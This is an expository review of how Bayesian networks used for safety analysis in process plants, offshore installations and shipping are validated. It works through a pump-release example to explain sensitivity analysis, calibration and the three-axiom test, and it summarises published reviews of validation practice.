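# Validation and predictive performance of Bayesian networks in process, offshore and maritime safety

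## Bayesian networks in industrial safety and what it means to validate one

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, together with a set of probabilities. An arrow from one variable to another shows that the second variable's probabilities depend on the first. When a user enters what they know about some of the variables, software calculates probabilities for the rest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the method in the 1980s for reasoning under uncertainty. Safety engineers later adopted it in the process industries (refineries, chemical plants, gas processing), on offshore oil and gas installations and in shipping. They use it to estimate the chance of leaks, blowouts (uncontrolled flows of oil or gas from a well), collisions and groundings. This is part of quantitative risk analysis, which estimates numerically how likely accidents are and how much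 harm they do.

Because such accidents are rare, engineers want a model of them but have difficulty checking it. Hänninen (2014), in *Bayesian networks for maritime traffic accident prevention*, recommended networks for shipping partly because they can combine scarce accident data with expert knowledge and are easy to update. She also warned that it can be hard to get probabilities from maritime experts and that validating the finished model can be difficult. The difficulty of validation depends on what the network contains and what its users want to learn from it.

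### Variables, arrows and tables

Each variable in a network has a list of possible states. For example, a valve may work or fail, and an alarm may stay silent, sound when it should or sound for no reason. Arrows connect the variables and may not form a loop. If an arrow runs from A to B, A is a parent of B. Every variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. If a variable has no parents, its table lists only the prior probability of each state.

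Zhang (2017), in *Predictive Risk Modelling with Bayesian Network for Maritime Applications*, a doctoral thesis on ship collisions and seafarers' injuries, gives the formal definition. A network pairs a graph with one conditional distribution per variable, and it rests on an assumption: given the states of its parents, a variable is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. The joint probability then splits into factors:

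P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

So the probability of any complete state of the system is the product of one entry from each table. This reduces how many probabilities the analyst has to specify. Ten two-state variables have 1,024 joint states, but if no variable has more than three parents, at most 80 numbers are needed to fill all the tables. However, whenever analysts leave out an arrow, they assume some independence in the real plant, and that assumption may be false.

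### The pump example

An invented example shows the arithmetic for a pump that handles a flammable liquid. Its seal may have aged (probability 0.1) and the line may go over pressure during the year (probability 0.05), and neither makes the other more likely. Both variables have an arrow into a third, "release", which is true if liquid escapes at any point in the year.

| Seal aged | Overpressure | Probability of the combination | Yearly probability of a release | Product |
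|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.855 | 0.001 | 0.000855 |
| yes | no | 0.095 | 0.02 | 0.0019 |
| no | yes | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.00225 |
| yes | yes | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0015 |

The products add up to 0.006505 a year, or roughly one release in 154 pump-years. A pump-year is one pump running for one year.

Now suppose that a release happens and nobody has yet looked at the seal. Bayes' theorem divides the probability of "aged seal and release" by the probability of "release":

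P(aged | release) = (0.0019 + 0.0015) / 0.006505 ≈ 0.52

Once a release is observed, the probability that the seal was aged rises from 0.10 to just over 0.5, and the probability of overpressure rises from 0.05 to 0.58. These add up to more than one because 23 per cent of releases involve both. If the pressure log then shows overpressure, the probability of an aged seal falls to 0.40, since overpressure already accounts for much of what happened. If the log shows no overpressure, the probability rises to 0.69. Observing the release has therefore made ageing and overpressure dependent, although they were independent before it.

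Engineers are now building this kind of updating into control software. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) puts a network inside a planner that routes an autonomous vessel to avoid collision and grounding. Measurements set the observable variables, and inference gives probabilities for the unobservable ones. The planner can use any network that meets three conditions. Some variables must be computable wherever the vessel might be, each hazardous event needs one variable for its occurrence and at least one for its severity, and the arrows must link these variables in the right order. These conditions concern only the network's structure, so a network with badly wrong probability tables could still meet them.

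### From fault trees to networks

Fault trees are older than Bayesian networks and still common. An analyst puts the accident at the top and works down through AND and OR gates to basic failures. Each basic failure either happens or does not, and the standard method treats them as independent. The pump is hard to model this way because an OR gate would make a release certain as soon as the seal aged, and the analyst would have to invent extra events to bring the probability back down to 0.02.

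In *Safety analysis in process facilities*, Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2011) compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network for a system that feeds propane to a scrubbing column. An automatic valve controls the pressure, with an operator and a manual valve as backup. The researchers converted the tree into a network by turning basic failures into variables without parents and gates into conditional probability tables. Both methods gave a 0.2720 probability that the control system fails. The network could also be used to infer likely causes from a failure. Given that the control system had failed, the probability that the operator had erred rose from 0.27 to 0.73.

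They then added an alarm, so that the operator closes the manual valve only when the alarm sounds, and chose the conditional probability tables to keep the operator's overall probability of error at 0.2696. The probability of system failure fell to 0.1179. Most of the operator's "errors" now occurred when the alarm was silent because the automatic valve was working, so they did no harm. The system became more reliable because the dependence between its components changed, even though no individual component improved.

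This is a good argument for using networks to represent dependence. It also means that an assumption about how two failures depend on each other can reduce the result by more than half, and data to support such assumptions are harder to find than data on single failure rates.

### Where the numbers come from

Conditional probability tables grow quickly as variables gain states and parents. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, counts (i − 1) × nᵏ values for a variable with i states and k parents of n states each. By this count, the pump's release table needs 4 values, and a three-state variable with two three-state parents needs 18. Zhang counts every entry, including those that follow because probabilities sum to one. In Zhang's example, a four-state variable with three four-state parents needs 256 values, or 128 if the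 analyst puts an intermediate variable between some of the parents and the child.

With plenty of records, an analyst can fill a table by counting. For each combination of parent states, the analyst calculates the fraction of cases in which the variable had the state of interest. Rohmer points out that this method fails when some combinations hardly ever occur. In the pump example, an analyst can expect 200 pump-years of records to include only one pump-year with both an aged seal and overpressure. If the records include any, the estimate for that entry will probably be 0 or 1 instead of the correct 0.3.

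One remedy, which Rohmer describes, treats an expert's opinion as a set of imaginary cases and adds the real cases to it. If an expert expects 3 releases in 10 such pump-years, and one real pump-year passes without a release, the estimate becomes 3/11, or 0.27. This estimate still rests mostly on the expert's opinion, which supplies 10 of the 11 pump-years.

Analysts call a network expert-built when its structure and probabilities come mainly from expert judgement, and data-trained when its probabilities, and often its arrows, are learned from records of cases. Zhang found that most ship-collision networks rely mainly on experts, who are typically asked how often other people and systems fail, a question outside their expertise. Data-trained networks have few cases to learn from. Zhang lists one maritime network with 46 variables based on 93 accidents, and another with 35 variables based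 on 73 accident reports.

Larger collections exist for equipment failures. The UK's Hydrocarbon Release Database holds almost 5,000 leaks from offshore installations since 1992, according to *Use of Historical Data to Provide Process Leak Frequency Estimates*, and analysts often apply its rates to onshore plants because they lack more specific data. The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers' (IOGP) *Risk assessment data directory* gives release frequencies for both offshore and onshore process equipment. *Updated Leak Frequency Modelling Based on the UK Hydrocarbon Release Database* (Bain, 2017) describes these rates as direct multipliers in the calculation, so a rate that is twice too high doubles the result. *Trends in Offshore Process Equipment Leak Frequencies* (Bain, 2021) reports that leak frequency generally fell over the years of collection.

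Another gap in accident files is that they contain only accidents. Zhang, reviewing studies of workplace injuries, explains that researchers can use such files to predict the type or severity of an accident once one has occurred, but not how likely it was to occur. To address this for seafarers' injuries, Zhang used a questionnaire that also covered people who had not been hurt. In the pump's case, a file of 500 release reports would show that about 52 per cent involved an aged seal, but nobody could calculate the probability of 0.0065 from it.

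Language models are a newer source of probabilities for Bayesian networks. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) gave models the structure of real-world networks and asked for the distribution of each variable given its parents. Combining those answers with data improved performance even when there were many data samples. It is less clear whether this would help with rare accidents, since written records of them are scarce as well as data.

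### Three things a network may claim

People take quite different things from a network like the pump's, and the evidence they would need differs too.

Often they want a ranking of causes. On the figures above, overpressure ranks ahead of ageing because it is present in 58 per cent of releases, compared with 52 per cent for ageing. Investigation reports on past releases can test this ranking, even without a count of the pumps that ran without trouble. The two shares are so close that the difference between them would reach two standard errors only after nearly 900 investigated releases, though wider gaps would need far fewer.

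They may also want to know the effect of a safety measure. If the operator replaces every seal before it ages, the yearly probability of a release falls from 0.0065 to 0.00345, a cut of 47 per cent. Preventing overpressure lowers it to 0.0029, a cut of 55 per cent. These are causal claims, and release reports cannot establish them. Suppose that aged seals are most common on badly maintained units, and that worn bearings on those units cause much of the leaking. New seals would then reduce releases by less than predicted, even if the table matched the records perfectly. An intervention would give better evidence, for instance replacing seals early on some pumps and comparing them with similar pumps that have no replacement programme.

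Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, explain that the standard software tools for working out the effects of decisions give invalid results when a network's arrows represent only statistical association. They reviewed 15 published papers from various fields and found that only about half of the networks came with an explicit statement of whether their builders meant the arrows to be causal or only associational.

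The absolute probability, 0.0065 a year, is the hardest claim to validate. An engineer needs it to compare a plant with a limit on tolerable risk, or to weigh the price of new seals against the releases they would prevent. Testing it requires large counts of both releases and pump-years. If 0.0065 is right, a site with 15 such pumps has a 38 per cent chance of having no releases in ten years. If the true figure is ten times lower, the chance is 91 per cent. Ten years without a release would therefore do little to distinguish between these two figures, although it would be strong evidence against a figure ten times higher than 0.0065.

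Validating one of a network's claims does not validate the others. Dividing all four release probabilities by ten makes the absolute probability of a release ten times lower, but the probability that the seal is aged, given a release, stays at 0.52, overpressure still ranks first, and new seals still cut the risk by 47 per cent. Setting all four probabilities to 0.0065 gives the correct total probability of a release but removes the ranking.

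The number can also be interpreted in two ways, which Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015) distinguish in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, a discussion paper from a group within the Society for Risk Analysis. A frequentist probability is the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation were repeated forever. A subjective probability is an assessor's degree of belief, given some background knowledge. Under the subjective interpretation, 0.0065 means that the assessor has the same degree of belief in a release as in drawing one particular ball at random from an urn of 154, and there is no true probability for the assessor to estimate correctly or incorrectly. Aven and Heide (2009), in *Reliability and validity of risk analysis*, conclude that reliability and validity mean different things under different approaches. Still, anyone who compares 0.0065 with a count of actual leaks is using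 it as a forecast of a frequency, whichever interpretation they prefer.

### The vocabulary of validation

Verification is checking that a model computes what its makers intended. UAH's *Model Verification and Validation Methods*, a set of slides from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, describes this as checking whether the model is "coded right". For the pump, an analyst adds up the four products by hand and compares the sum with the software's output. If someone had swapped the last two release probabilities, the software would give 0.0165 instead of 0.0065. Khakzad and colleagues' comparison of their fault tree and network is also verification. Both give 0.2720, which is good evidence that the conversion was correct but does not show whether the model describes the real propane system accurately.

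Validation is checking that a model describes the real system well enough for its stated use. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which UAH quotes, accuracy is also judged "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". For example, a pump network used to decide which seals to inspect first must rank them correctly, while one used to show that a plant meets a legal limit must estimate the regulated value accurately. Barons and colleagues caution that many fields use "verification" and "validation" interchangeably, and sometimes inconsistently, so "validated" may refer to either in a paper about a network.

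The aims of validation also vary. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* lists establishing confidence in a model, identifying more hazards and improving the agreement of its output with empirical data. Only the last requires records of what happened. Analysts don't need accident records to run the three-axiom test, which checks whether the output changes as expected when inputs change, or to have experts review a network under the framework of seven validity tests that Zhang describes.

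In risk analysis, reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent analyses of the same system give the same result. If two teams study the same pump and one estimates 0.0065 and the other 0.02, at least one estimate is poor. If both estimate 0.0065, their agreement is only partly reassuring, because both may have taken their leak rates from the same database.

The base rate is how often an event happens in the whole population. For the pumps it is 0.0065 a year. A pump with an aged seal has a probability of 0.034, about five times the base rate.

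Medicine has settled definitions for terms that concern prediction. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration as the agreement between predicted and observed outcomes. If a network is well calibrated, a release should occur in about 2 of every 100 pump-years to which it assigns a probability of 0.02. The loosest check compares only averages, such as the 6.5 releases expected in 1,000 pump-years with the number that occurred. A stricter check compares predictions with outcomes across the whole range of predicted probabilities, and may show that a network is accurate for ordinary pumps but greatly overestimates the risk for the worst ones.

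Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure is the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains it by pairing every case that had the event with every case that did not. The C-statistic is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the case with the event. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the pump's tables are correct, the network scores about 0.89, with ties counting as half.

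A network can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which the predicted risks are 7 and 1 per cent and the observed risks are 70 and 10 per cent. The predictions are in the right order but ten times too low. A shift in the base rate can cause poor calibration. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* tested existing models on populations with different rates of the disease, so it adjusted each model's baseline, which changes the predicted risks but not discrimination. Similarly, a pump network that uses offshore leak rates for a refinery might rank the pumps correctly but get every probability wrong.

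An out-of-sample test compares a model's predictions with cases that were not used to build it. An analyst might fill in the pump's tables from records for 2005 to 2015 and then predict the releases of 2016 to 2020 or, better, those at another company's plant. Efthimiou and colleagues call performance on the original data "apparent" and warn that it overstates the predictive performance of a model that estimates many numbers from few cases, a problem known as overfitting. Ideally, they say, researchers who did not build the model would test it on new data. Such data accumulate slowly for rare events. At 0.0065 releases per pump-year, collecting a test set with ten releases takes more than 1,500 pump-years.

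## What literature reviews report about validation practice

Several groups have reviewed published models to see how often analysts attempt validation. Other reviews of the same literature record where people use Bayesian networks, how experts supply the probabilities or how authors define risk, and some of their findings are indirectly relevant to validation.

### Safety research in general

Sadeghi and Goerlandt made the broadest count in *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2021). They searched the Web of Science for papers published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. Each paper had to match one term from "safety", "risk", "reliability" and "resilience", and one from "model", "method", "approach" and "framework". Their sample contained 151 papers, of which 58 came from 2018 and 2019, so it describes the end of the decade better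 than the beginning.

For each paper, the reviewers recorded the safety concept, the type of model, the industry, the country, the stage in the system's life cycle, the approach to validation and the word used for validation. They counted every attempt to validate a model, whether or not the model did well.

Sadeghi and Goerlandt then tested whether attempts at validation were more common in some kinds of paper than in others. They found no link between validation attempts and the type of model, industry, country, life-cycle stage or safety concept, with all five p-values between 0.50 and 0.60. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those in the sample if no real link existed, so values this high are not evidence of a link.

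The results do not rule out a difference between industries or methods either, because dividing 151 papers by industry or method leaves small groups. If 30 of the papers were about shipping and about half of all papers attempted validation, the shipping papers would have to differ from the rest by about 20 percentage points for the difference to reach two standard errors. A 10-point difference would probably go undetected. Still, the sample provides no evidence that methods with explicit probabilities are checked more often than qualitative ones, as one might expect.

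Sadeghi's thesis, *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries*, covers both academic work and industrial practice. It concludes that validation "is not a common practice among researchers", and that practitioners find it hard because they lack clear guidance. The finding about practitioners is valuable because many of the risk analyses that companies commission for a plant or a platform never appear in a journal, so a count of papers misses them.

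In the thesis, Sadeghi also proposes 15 tests for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique for finding hazards in the way a system is controlled. Sadeghi evaluated the tests by interviewing experts in the technique, who liked the step-by-step guidance. Their approval suggests that people would use the tests, but it is weak evidence that the tests catch bad analyses. Sadeghi calls for further trials of the tests' practical usefulness.

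Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, reviewed the literature on validation itself, which they found scarce compared with the wide industrial use of quantitative risk analysis. They grouped it under three questions: what theorists mean by validity, which features of an analysis and which frameworks help to validate it, and what evidence supports the claims people make for such analyses. The last question is the most demanding because a reviewer must first write down the claim, which may be only that the analysis helps a design team discuss hazards.

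Suokas, who wrote a 1985 thesis on the reliability and validity of safety analysis, described three checks that recur in this literature. In a reality check, the analyst compares the results with operating experience at similar installations. In a benchmark, a second team analyses the same installation in parallel. In a peer review, technical experts examine the output. All three use information from outside the model, whereas sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes inputs and observes the output, can be done with the model alone.

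### Maritime risk analyses and uncertainty

Goerlandt and Montewka (2015), in *Maritime transportation risk analysis*, reviewed 58 applications from 1970 to 2014, each of which analysed the risk of shipping accidents in a particular waterway or sea area using Bayesian networks or other methods. They recorded eight characteristics of each application, including its definition of risk, its tools for measuring risk, the kinds of evidence it accepted and its tools for expressing confidence in the result. The eight did not include whether anyone had validated the analysis.

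The reviewers found that very few of the applications accounted systematically for uncertainty, either about the evidence or about the limits of the risk model itself. They marked separately any application that mentioned a need to consider uncertainty without assessing it. They also admitted that some of their coding was open to dispute, especially when they had to infer an author's philosophy of risk (realist, constructivist or something between) from a paper that never discussed it. Whether an application assessed uncertainty was much easier to determine, so the finding about uncertainty is more reliable than their classification of philosophies.

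Goerlandt and Montewka looked for four ways of expressing uncertainty. The pump example from the previous section illustrates how much information each would add to the figure of 0.0065 releases a year.

An analyst could rate the strength of the knowledge behind the figure, for instance calling it weak because one expert supplied the 0.3 for an aged seal under overpressure.

A second option is to quantify the uncertainty. If that probability could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the yearly probability of a release lies between 0.0055 and 0.0075. The range is narrow because the two conditions seldom occur together. Zhang complains in a thesis that analysts recognise uncertainty but seldom address it. For ship collisions, Zhang quantified it by giving each probability in the network an upper and a lower bound.

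The analyst could also weigh rival hypotheses about the structure. The pump network assumes that ageing and overpressure are independent, but they may tend to occur together on badly run units. If both are present in 2 per cent of pump-years rather than 0.5 per cent, and each is as common overall as before, the yearly probability of a release rises by half, to 0.0100. An analyst who found the two structures equally plausible would report 0.0082. In this example, leaving out one arrow affects the result more than varying the least certain entry in the table over a wide range.

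Finally, the analyst could state the likely direction of any bias. Offshore leaks are becoming rarer, so a figure based on old records is probably too high.

Describing uncertainty is not validation, because an analyst can do it without comparing the model with anything. But it affects what a later test can show. If an analyst gives an estimate of 0.0065 with no range, nobody can tell whether an observed rate of 0.010 contradicts the analysis or lies within what the analyst thought possible.

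Goerlandt and Montewka found that maritime analysts tie risk strongly to probability, but their scheme of measurement tools also includes indicators, which are measures that stand in for accidents. The number of close encounters between ships would be one example. Analysts can test a stated probability of collision directly against a count of collisions, but to test an indicator they must first establish how it relates to collisions and validate that relation.

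### Reviews of Bayesian networks

Reviews of Bayesian networks mostly describe how people build and use them. Hänninen counted the maritime safety papers in the Scopus database that mention the method and found none from 2004 and 16 from 2013. She lists validation among the difficulties with these networks, along with poor data quality and an incomplete understanding of how accidents happen.

Zhang's survey of expert-built maritime networks tabulates eight entries, from a 2003 collision model for large passenger ships to work published in 2013. The table lists the event each network models, how the number of probabilities that experts must supply was reduced, and how each probability was obtained, but it has no column for validation. In four of the entries, experts gave the probabilities directly. Others used verbal terms converted by fuzzy logic, a printed probability scale, or comparisons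 between pairs of factors. Elsewhere, Zhang mentions that developers have relied on expert verification, comparison with similar studies, cross-validation against data and, widely, sensitivity analysis, but does not say how many used each.

*Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries* (Zerrouki et al., 2020) covers work from 2006 to 2018 and groups it by purpose: accident modelling, maintenance and fault diagnosis. These purposes differ greatly in how easily a prediction can be checked. A technician can open a valve the same afternoon a network diagnoses it as blocked, but a plant may run for decades without the kind of major fire a network predicts. A count of validated networks across all three purposes would therefore reflect the mix of purposes as much as the validation habits of accident modellers.

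*Towards Integration of Security and Safety Measures for Critical Infrastructures* includes a research question on how developers validated their models' performance. The reviewers searched Scopus, the Web of Science and the ACM's database of computing papers for work from January 2011 to September 2020 that combined safety with security, meaning protection from deliberate attack. They accepted only studies in English that developed a new method or tool. Of the 64 accepted, 51 used Bayesian networks, 10 used graph theory (the mathematics of points joined by lines) and 3 used both.

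The main checks reported in the review were statistical analysis, expert evaluation and sensitivity analysis. About a third of the models had been evaluated in real time, while the rest relied on simulation or theory. The sample covers very different problems, including accidents in sea lanes, third-party damage to pipelines and intrusions on a vehicle's internal data network. Engineers can repeatedly stage electronic attacks to test an intrusion detector but cannot stage ship collisions, so the real-time evaluations may well be concentrated among the detectors. The one-third figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of accident models tested in operation.

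The label "statistical analysis" is also broad. It could cover testing a network on the records used to estimate its probability tables, or on records that played no part in building it. The first kind of test usually overstates how well the network predicts, for the reason Efthimiou and colleagues gave for clinical models. The two kinds belong in separate columns because readers cannot tell from the label alone which one was used.

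Barons and colleagues' review, described in the previous section, examined how Bayesian networks are reported. If authors do not state whether a network's arrows are causal, someone validating it does not know whether to look for a matching association in the records or for the effect of an intervention.

### What each review recorded

The table compares these reviews. The last two rows come from medicine, where reviewers have distinguished the kinds of validation more carefully.

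| Review | Material | What the reviewers recorded about validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Goerlandt | 151 papers in *Safety Science*, 2010–2019 | Any attempt to validate the model, the approach taken and the word used for it |
| Goerlandt and colleagues | Writing on the validity of quantitative risk analysis | Theories of validity, frameworks for testing it, and evidence for the claims made |
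| Goerlandt and Montewka | 58 maritime risk analyses, 1970–2014 | Treatment of uncertainty; validation was not a category |
| Hänninen | Maritime papers on Bayesian networks, 2004–2013 | Number of papers; validation appears as a difficulty |
| Zhang | 8 entries on expert-built maritime networks, 2003–2013 | Methods of obtaining probabilities; types of check named without figures |
| Zerrouki and colleagues | Networks for chemical and process plants, 2006–2018 | Purpose of the network |
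| *Towards Integration of Security and Safety Measures for Critical Infrastructures* | 64 studies, 54 of them with Bayesian networks, 2011–2020 | Statistical analysis, expert evaluation or sensitivity analysis; real-time evaluation |
| Barons and colleagues | 15 published networks from various fields | Whether authors state that arrows are causal |
| *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* | Economic models of health programmes | Internal and external validation, with sensitivity analysis counted separately |
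| *The neglected model validation of antimicrobial resistance transmission models* | 170 papers on the spread of drug-resistant infections | Eight criteria, including sensitivity analysis and comparison with external data |

None of these counts gives the share of industrial Bayesian networks that have been tested out of sample. Neither the *Safety Science* sample nor the safety-and-security sample extends beyond September 2020, so they don't cover later practice, including the use of language models to fill in probability tables.

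### How the definition changes the percentage

The two medical reviews show how much the share of models counted as validated depends on the definition of validation. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* reports a sensitivity analysis in 97 per cent of studies, internal validation alone in 16 per cent, external validation alone in 5 per cent and both in 11 per cent. (These last three groups must be separate, because the share with both could not otherwise be larger than the share with external validation.) Internal validation examines the model's workings and the data behind it, while external validation compares the model with data from elsewhere.

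The proportion of these models that counts as validated therefore depends on the definition of validation. It is at least 97 per cent if sensitivity analysis counts, 32 per cent if only explicit validation of either kind counts, and 16 per cent if validation requires external data. The safety-and-security review includes sensitivity analysis among its validation methods, so its findings are not comparable with a count that treats sensitivity analysis separately.

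*The neglected model validation of antimicrobial resistance transmission models* reports similar findings. Of 170 papers, 39 (23 per cent) reported both a validation and a sensitivity analysis. Of those 39, 19 gave little or no information about how the validation was done, which leaves 20 papers (12 per cent of the sample) whose readers could judge it. Fourteen of the 39 compared predictions with external data, though some described the comparison in too little detail to follow. These 14 are 8 per cent of the sample, but the true share making such comparisons could be somewhat higher, because the 39 exclude papers that did so without a sensitivity analysis. None of the 39 described verifying the computer code.

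The health-worker review also found that validation varied with the type of model, a pattern Sadeghi and Goerlandt did not find in safety research. None of the decision trees (diagrams of choices and chance events) had any reported validation. Of the 11 Markov models, which move patients step by step between states of health, 3 did. Almost all the microsimulations and dynamic models, which follow individuals or whole populations over time, had at least one validation. This may be because elaborate simulations attract larger teams or more sceptical referees, rather than because they are easier to test.

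Percentages also depend on what the reviewer counts as one model. In Zhang's account of the maritime literature, later networks reuse probabilities from earlier ones. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian society that sets ship standards and inspects against them, produced the passenger-ship collision network mentioned above in 2003. Hänninen and colleagues took probabilities from it for a 2012 network that estimated the number of collisions in the Gulf of Finland. A 2013 network on the effect of a new navigation service kept most of its values from the DNV model and a related network on groundings. A reviewer counting papers would record separate models, but an error in one of DNV's tables could be present in several of them. If each paper reported that its results agreed with earlier work, the agreement would partly reflect the shared numbers.

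A reviewer who codes only a model's original document can also miss later checks, such as the sensitivity analysis of the DNV model that Hänninen and Kujala published in 2012, nine years after the model appeared. To count fairly, reviewers would have to follow each network through its later versions and record who checked which part, which is far more work than coding papers one at a time.

### From counts of practice to accuracy

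Even a perfect count of validated models, based on an agreed definition of validation, would not show how good the models are, partly because reviewers can only code what papers report. A team may leave out a check for lack of space, which makes validation practice look worse than it is. A team may also get a bad result and rebuild the model without reporting it, and journals probably prefer models that appear to work. Both of these make the models look better than they are.

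A validation check is informative only if bad models tend to fail it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 200 networks estimate accident probabilities well enough for their purpose and the other 100 do not. An easy check passes 95 of the good networks and 85 of the bad ones, so 53 per cent of those that pass are good, barely more than the 50 per cent at the start. A harder check passes 90 of the good networks and 20 of the bad ones, so 82 per cent of those that pass are good. If a review reported that every author had used the easy check, the field would look diligent, but readers would learn almost nothing about whether to trust a particular network. If only one author in ten had used the harder check, the field's record would look much worse, but the few networks that passed would deserve more confidence.

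Readers need to know how often each kind of check passes models that are wrong. To measure this, researchers would have to apply sensitivity analysis, expert review and the other checks to networks whose accuracy they already know, perhaps because plenty of outcome data exist, and count how often the inaccurate ones pass. *Towards Integration of Security and Safety Measures for Critical Infrastructures* ends with a call for research of this kind, on the accuracy and efficiency of validation methods. Until someone does this research, the case for each check has to rest on how it works and on the instances in which people have tried it.

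## Sensitivity analysis and the three-axiom test

An analyst can run a sensitivity analysis by changing a probability in the network or by entering an observation. The method needs only the model, so it works even for accidents that have never happened. The textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* recommends it for checking that a network is correct and for learning how best to use it. The chapter treats field testing, in which people actually use the network, as a separate step.

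### Changing a probability

Sensitivity to parameters is the effect on the output of changing one entry in a conditional probability table. If the analyst has entered no observations, as Zhang explains, the output is a linear function of any one entry x:

P(output) = C₁x + C₂

The slope C₁ is the sensitivity value. It equals the output when x is 1 minus the output when x is 0. The relation is linear because the output is a sum of products, each containing the entry x at most once.

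In the pump example, let x be the yearly probability of a release when the seal has aged and the line goes over pressure, originally 0.3. These two conditions coincide in 0.005 of pump-years, and the other three combinations contribute 0.005005 between them:

P(release) = 0.005x + 0.005005

At x = 0.3 this gives 0.006505, as before. The table gives the slope for each of the six probabilities in the network and the effect of doubling that probability.

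| Probability | Current value | Sensitivity value | Effect on the output of doubling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal aged | 0.1 | 0.031 | +47% |
| Overpressure | 0.05 | 0.072 | +55% |
| Release, neither condition | 0.001 | 0.855 | +13% |
| Release, aged seal only | 0.02 | 0.095 | +29% |
| Release, overpressure only | 0.05 | 0.045 | +35% |
| Release, both conditions | 0.3 | 0.005 | +23% |

The probability that a pump with neither condition leaks has the highest sensitivity value, but doubling it matters less than doubling any of the others. Its slope of 0.855 describes the effect of moving the probability all the way from 0 to 1, and nobody thinks it is wrong by that much. To find out which errors matter, the analyst has to multiply each slope by a plausible error, and the network contains no information about how large the errors might be.

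If a variable has more than two states, raising the probability of one state means lowering the others. The usual rule keeps the others in the same proportion to each other. Suppose the probabilities of no leak, a small leak and a large leak are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Raising the probability of a large leak to 0.04 leaves 0.96 for the other two states, whose probabilities become 0.882 and 0.078.

Once the analyst enters an observation, the graph of the output against x is usually a curve. Rohmer gives its general form as one linear function divided by another, and illustrates it with a medical network. The output is the probability of a brain tumour in a patient who has raised blood calcium but is not in a coma, and the entry x is the probability of coma in patients with raised calcium and no tumour. The output equals 0.03/(1.03 − x). At the network's own value of x, 0.80, the probability of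 a tumour is 0.13, but at 0.95 it would be 0.375, so an error of 0.15 in one entry can nearly triple the output.

Changing one entry at a time also misses interactions. Doubling the probability of an aged seal adds 0.0031 to the pump's yearly probability of a release, and doubling the probability of overpressure adds 0.0036. Doubling both adds 0.0078, more than the two increases combined, because more pumps then have both conditions. Analysts can vary several entries together, but Rohmer warns that this quickly becomes intractable. A network with 80 entries has 3,160 pairs of entries and more than 82,000 sets of three. Rohmer also describes a newer approach, borrowed from outside the field, that varies all the entries at once.

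### Entering an observation

Sensitivity to findings is the extent to which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Analysts measure it with three quantities:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

H(X | Y) = Σ P(y) H(X | Y = y)

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is highest when all states are equally likely, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X once Y is known. The difference, H(X) − H(X | Y), is the mutual information I(X, Y), which is zero if X and Y are independent.

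Because releases from the pump are rare, the entropy of "release" is only 0.0566 bits. Knowing whether the line went over pressure reduces it to 0.0464 bits on average, so the mutual information between the two is 0.0102 bits. The mutual information between "release" and the condition of the seal is 0.0053 bits. If the tables are right, the pressure log is about twice as informative as an inspection of the seal.

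In *Analysis of maritime transport accidents using Bayesian Networks*, Fan, Yang and colleagues used mutual information to select the most important factors in a network of ship accidents. They took 161 accidents involving 208 vessels from British and Canadian investigation reports for 2012 to 2017, and classified the accidents into nine types, including collision, grounding and fire. Of the 16 factors they examined, the ship's operation at the time (towing, fishing, on passage and so on) shared the most information with the type of accident, at 0.283 bits out of 2.95. Weather shared the least, at 0.019 bits. They kept the six factors that shared more than 0.09 bits, roughly the average.

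Every record describes an accident, so mutual information here measures how well a factor distinguishes one type of accident from another. If bad weather tripled the frequency of every type, the mutual information between weather and accident type would be zero. These results therefore do not show that weather has little effect on safety at sea.

### The three axioms

The three-axiom test is a sensitivity analysis with stated conditions for passing. Later papers usually trace it to *The use of Bayesian network modelling for maintenance planning* by Jones, Jenkinson and colleagues (2010). However, Jones (2009), in *A Risk-Based Maintenance Methodology of Industrial Systems*, had already set out the axioms in a doctoral thesis at Liverpool John Moores University. In paraphrase, they are:

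1. A slight rise or fall in the probability of each parent should produce a corresponding rise or fall in the probability of the child, the variable its arrow points to.
2. As a parent's probabilities vary, the size of its influence on the child should stay consistent.
3. Changing a set of inputs together should have a greater total influence than changing only some of them.

Jones presented the test as "a sensitivity analysis for partial validation of the model", so the term "partial validation" dates from 2009 or earlier.

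The idea of checking the direction of change is older. Eleye-Datubo, Wall and colleagues (2006), in *Enabling a Powerful Marine and Offshore Decision-Support Solution Through Bayesian Network Technique*, built a network for evacuating a ship. One of their co-authors, Jin Wang, later supervised Jones's thesis. They reasoned that if a model follows the real world, its outputs must rise and fall with its inputs. When they lowered the probability of a spreading fire from 0.20 to 0.16, the probability that evacuation was necessary fell from 0.355 to 0.339, and when they raised the fire probability to 0.24, it rose to 0.372, as they expected. However, this result does not show that the network follows the real world, because many models that do not would behave the same way.

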